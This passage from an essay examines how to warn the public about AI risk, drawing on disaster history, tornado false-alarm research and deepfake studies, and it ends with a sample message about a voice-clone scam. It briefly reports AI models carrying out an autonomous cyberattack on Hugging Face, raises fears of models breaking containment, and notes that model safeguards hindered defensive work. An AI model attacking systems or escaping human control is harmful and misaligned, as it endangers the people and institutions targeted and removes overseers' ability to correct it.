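Some historical cases support this. The Option Space, a newsletter, compared several disasters and found that international agreements tended to follow when institutions and solutions already existed. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, governments agreed on two binding conventions within five months, largely because the International Atomic Energy Agency could convene both sides of the Cold War. The Fukushima accident in 2011 got the same maximum severity rating but led only to a nonbinding plan. Scientists warned about the ozone layer in 1974, and industry fought regulation for a decade. The discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 led to a treaty two years later, by which time the chemical company DuPont had developed profitable substitutes. A few well-known cases can't show how often a well-prepared warning fails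 anyway.

Other people who share Elmore's worries think no disaster is needed to make people care. They argue that most people would care about the danger if they paid attention and understood it, and that concern has grown for years without a catastrophe. They also argue that AI differs from most dangers politicians face. A senator can safely wait for a bridge to collapse before voting for inspections, but an AI disaster could kill the senator too. They cite nuclear weapons as a case where governments understood a technology's power before anyone had detonated a bomb.

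The nuclear example is limited evidence that explaining a danger leads to restraint. Governments that understood the bomb's potential before 1945 responded by trying to build one first. A politician who accepts that AI could be immensely powerful may likewise want it sooner. Explanation can convince people that a technology is dangerous, but they still need a reason to think that holding back is safer than racing ahead.

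### Defense or slower development

For people who want AI development to slow down, another drawback of misuse incidents is that the natural response to a fraud is better protection against fraud. In *Will there be warning shots?* (If Anyone Builds It, 2025), Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies might reply that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build a better AI for fighting pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked a model into helping, the companies might say that a smarter model would have refused.

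Yudkowsky and Soares think the response to a shock depends on what powerful people already want. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials had already wanted to. Likewise, a minor AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence if enough politicians already favored one.

The Hugging Face attack led to demands for both better defenses and limits on AI development. The company's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million in computing power to help build cyber defenses, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Senator Bernie Sanders reportedly planned a bill to ban work on superintelligence and pause AI development more broadly (IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through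 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026)).

Supporters of defense don't see Delangue's request as a distraction. OpenAI expects freely available models to soon match the abilities of those that attacked Hugging Face, so hospitals and power companies will need protection whatever one developer does. Limits on access can also hurt defenders. When Hugging Face tried to investigate the attack with American models, the models' safeguards hindered the work, so the company turned to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, according to the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face*.

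Adaptation is a good answer to scams and most hacking, where victims can recover and improve their defenses. Even Toner expects it to work much less well against AI systems that escape human control. People who warn about AI should therefore choose incidents that match the policy they want. Someone who uses a robotic scam call to argue for a pause in AI development invites the reply that a call-back rule would be cheaper. The Hugging Face attack is a much better argument for independent investigations or slower development.

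### What false alarms cost

A person who warns early may be wrong in public, as many people think OpenAI was about GPT-2. Weather forecasters have the best data on how much harm such mistakes do, because about three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms.

In a 2009 paper, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004 across areas with different false-alarm rates, allowing for other factors that affect casualties. A false-alarm rate one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between areas) was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. This is evidence that people respond less to warnings after false alarms.

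Surveys have been more reassuring. JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States and reported in 2019 that a county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether people said they took shelter. Most people didn't know the rate and thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. The casualty figures deserve more weight because they reflect what people did, not what they remembered or said. But areas with many false alarms may also differ from other areas in ways the casualty analysis missed.

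Warnings may work better when they include a probability. In an experiment published in 2015, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn asked participants to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads, based on a forecast and a recommendation. Slightly reducing false alarms made no significant difference. But when the forecast included the chance of freezing, participants followed the recommendation more often and made better decisions.

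A warning can be worth acting on even when most warnings like it are false alarms. If a precaution costs $1,000 and prevents a loss of $50,000, it is worth taking as long as more than one warning in 50 is right. Someone who recommends a family code word can be wrong very often without doing much harm. A long pause in AI development would cost far more, so justifying one would take stronger evidence or a much larger possible loss.

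Warnings about AI are harder to check than tornado warnings. People know within an hour or so whether a tornado has come, but a warning that AI will do terrible damage "soon" has no deadline. Critics can call it a false alarm after a quiet year, while supporters can always say the damage is still to come. Experts can also learn from a tornado forecaster's long record, but someone who warns of human extinction can't build up a record of correct warnings, because nobody would be left to check them.

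### What warnings do to their audience

General warnings can also have side effects. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) reports two online survey experiments in which information about deepfakes didn't make participants better at spotting manipulated political videos. It did make them more likely to think the videos they watched were fake, even when the videos were real. Such distrust could add to the liar's dividend.

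Specific teaching may work better than a general warning. One researcher wrote in The Conway Daily Sun that both written information about political deepfakes and interactive games improved people's ability to spot them. This could be because specific teaching gives people something to check, while a general warning merely makes them suspicious. A warning is likely to stay useful longer if it teaches a procedure, such as looking for the full recording at its original source, instead of a list of visible signs.

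Critics often object that warnings about extinction distract from the harm AI already does. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 participants, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. They randomly assigned participants to see news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, then asked how worried they were about different risks. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. People in all groups worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

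This is good evidence against the objection as far as public opinion goes. It doesn't show that legislators, who have limited time, or foundations, which have limited money, can attend to both present and future harms without neglecting one. Worry about present harms also doesn't automatically lead to worry about future ones, so a speaker who uses a scam call to warn about a possible catastrophe has to explain how the two are connected.

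### How to describe a failed attack

Near-miss experiments show that a harmless outcome often reassures people, so a speaker who describes a failed attack should say what part luck played. Sandman (2014) recommends emphasizing how close the disaster came and playing down how well people coped, but speakers should follow this advice only as far as the facts allow. If a payment rule would have stopped an attempted fraud anyway, the speaker should say so, because an audience that later learns about the rule will trust the next warning less.

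Sandman also advises people to show first how often similar events end in real losses. Suppose a company knows that one scam call in 200 succeeds and costs it $40,000. It then loses an average of $200 per call, and if it gets 50 calls a year, it should expect to lose money about once every four years. A run of failed calls doesn't make a loss "overdue", though Sandman thinks safety professionals are prone to that mistake. Nobody has a comparable rate for disasters caused by highly capable AI, so people who warn about them have to rely on other evidence, such as how quickly the systems are improving.

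The speaker should also say how quickly attackers' tools are improving. Sandman describes nurses who break infection-control rules without infecting anyone and learn that lapses usually do no harm. When they then treat a patient with Ebola, the same lapse can kill them. A lax payment rule may fail just as suddenly when voice clones improve.

Anyone who warns about AI risk should also say what would show the warning to be wrong. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* suggests designing a demonstration for politicians or military leaders and asking them to agree beforehand that something must be done if it succeeds. The person giving the warning should likewise say beforehand what they would conclude if the demonstration failed.

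Finally, people who hear a warning need to know what they can do. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned that AI could end humanity. Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that Coxon had not answered the most essential question of what people were supposed to do about it.

Suppose a bookkeeper at a small building firm gets a scam call and sends this message to colleagues:

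> Somebody rang me today with an AI version of Dana's voice and asked for $18,000. It sounded like a satnav. Nobody is going to fall for that, so don't worry about it.

The bookkeeper could write this instead:

> Somebody called me today using an AI version of Dana's voice and asked for $18,000. It sounded robotic, and luckily Dana was sitting across from me, but our payment rules wouldn't have stopped me from sending the money. In 2023 a reporter needed five minutes of his own speech to clone his voice well enough to fool his bank. Now a few seconds can be enough for a clone with realistic pauses and breaths, and Dana has an hour of talks online. From Monday, please call back on the number in our files before you pay anyone more than $2,000 because of a phone call, even if Dana says it's urgent. We'll log every call-back and make a few test calls with a good clone. If we find no convincing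 fakes in a year and nobody falls for the tests, I was wrong about the risk, and we can reconsider the rule.

The second message takes a minute longer to read, and following it means making a few phone calls a month. It doesn't mention superintelligence, because a bad scam call is no evidence about that. The log also reduces the selection effect, because calling the real Dana exposes even a perfect clone. A year without any fakes in the log would therefore be a good reason to relax.
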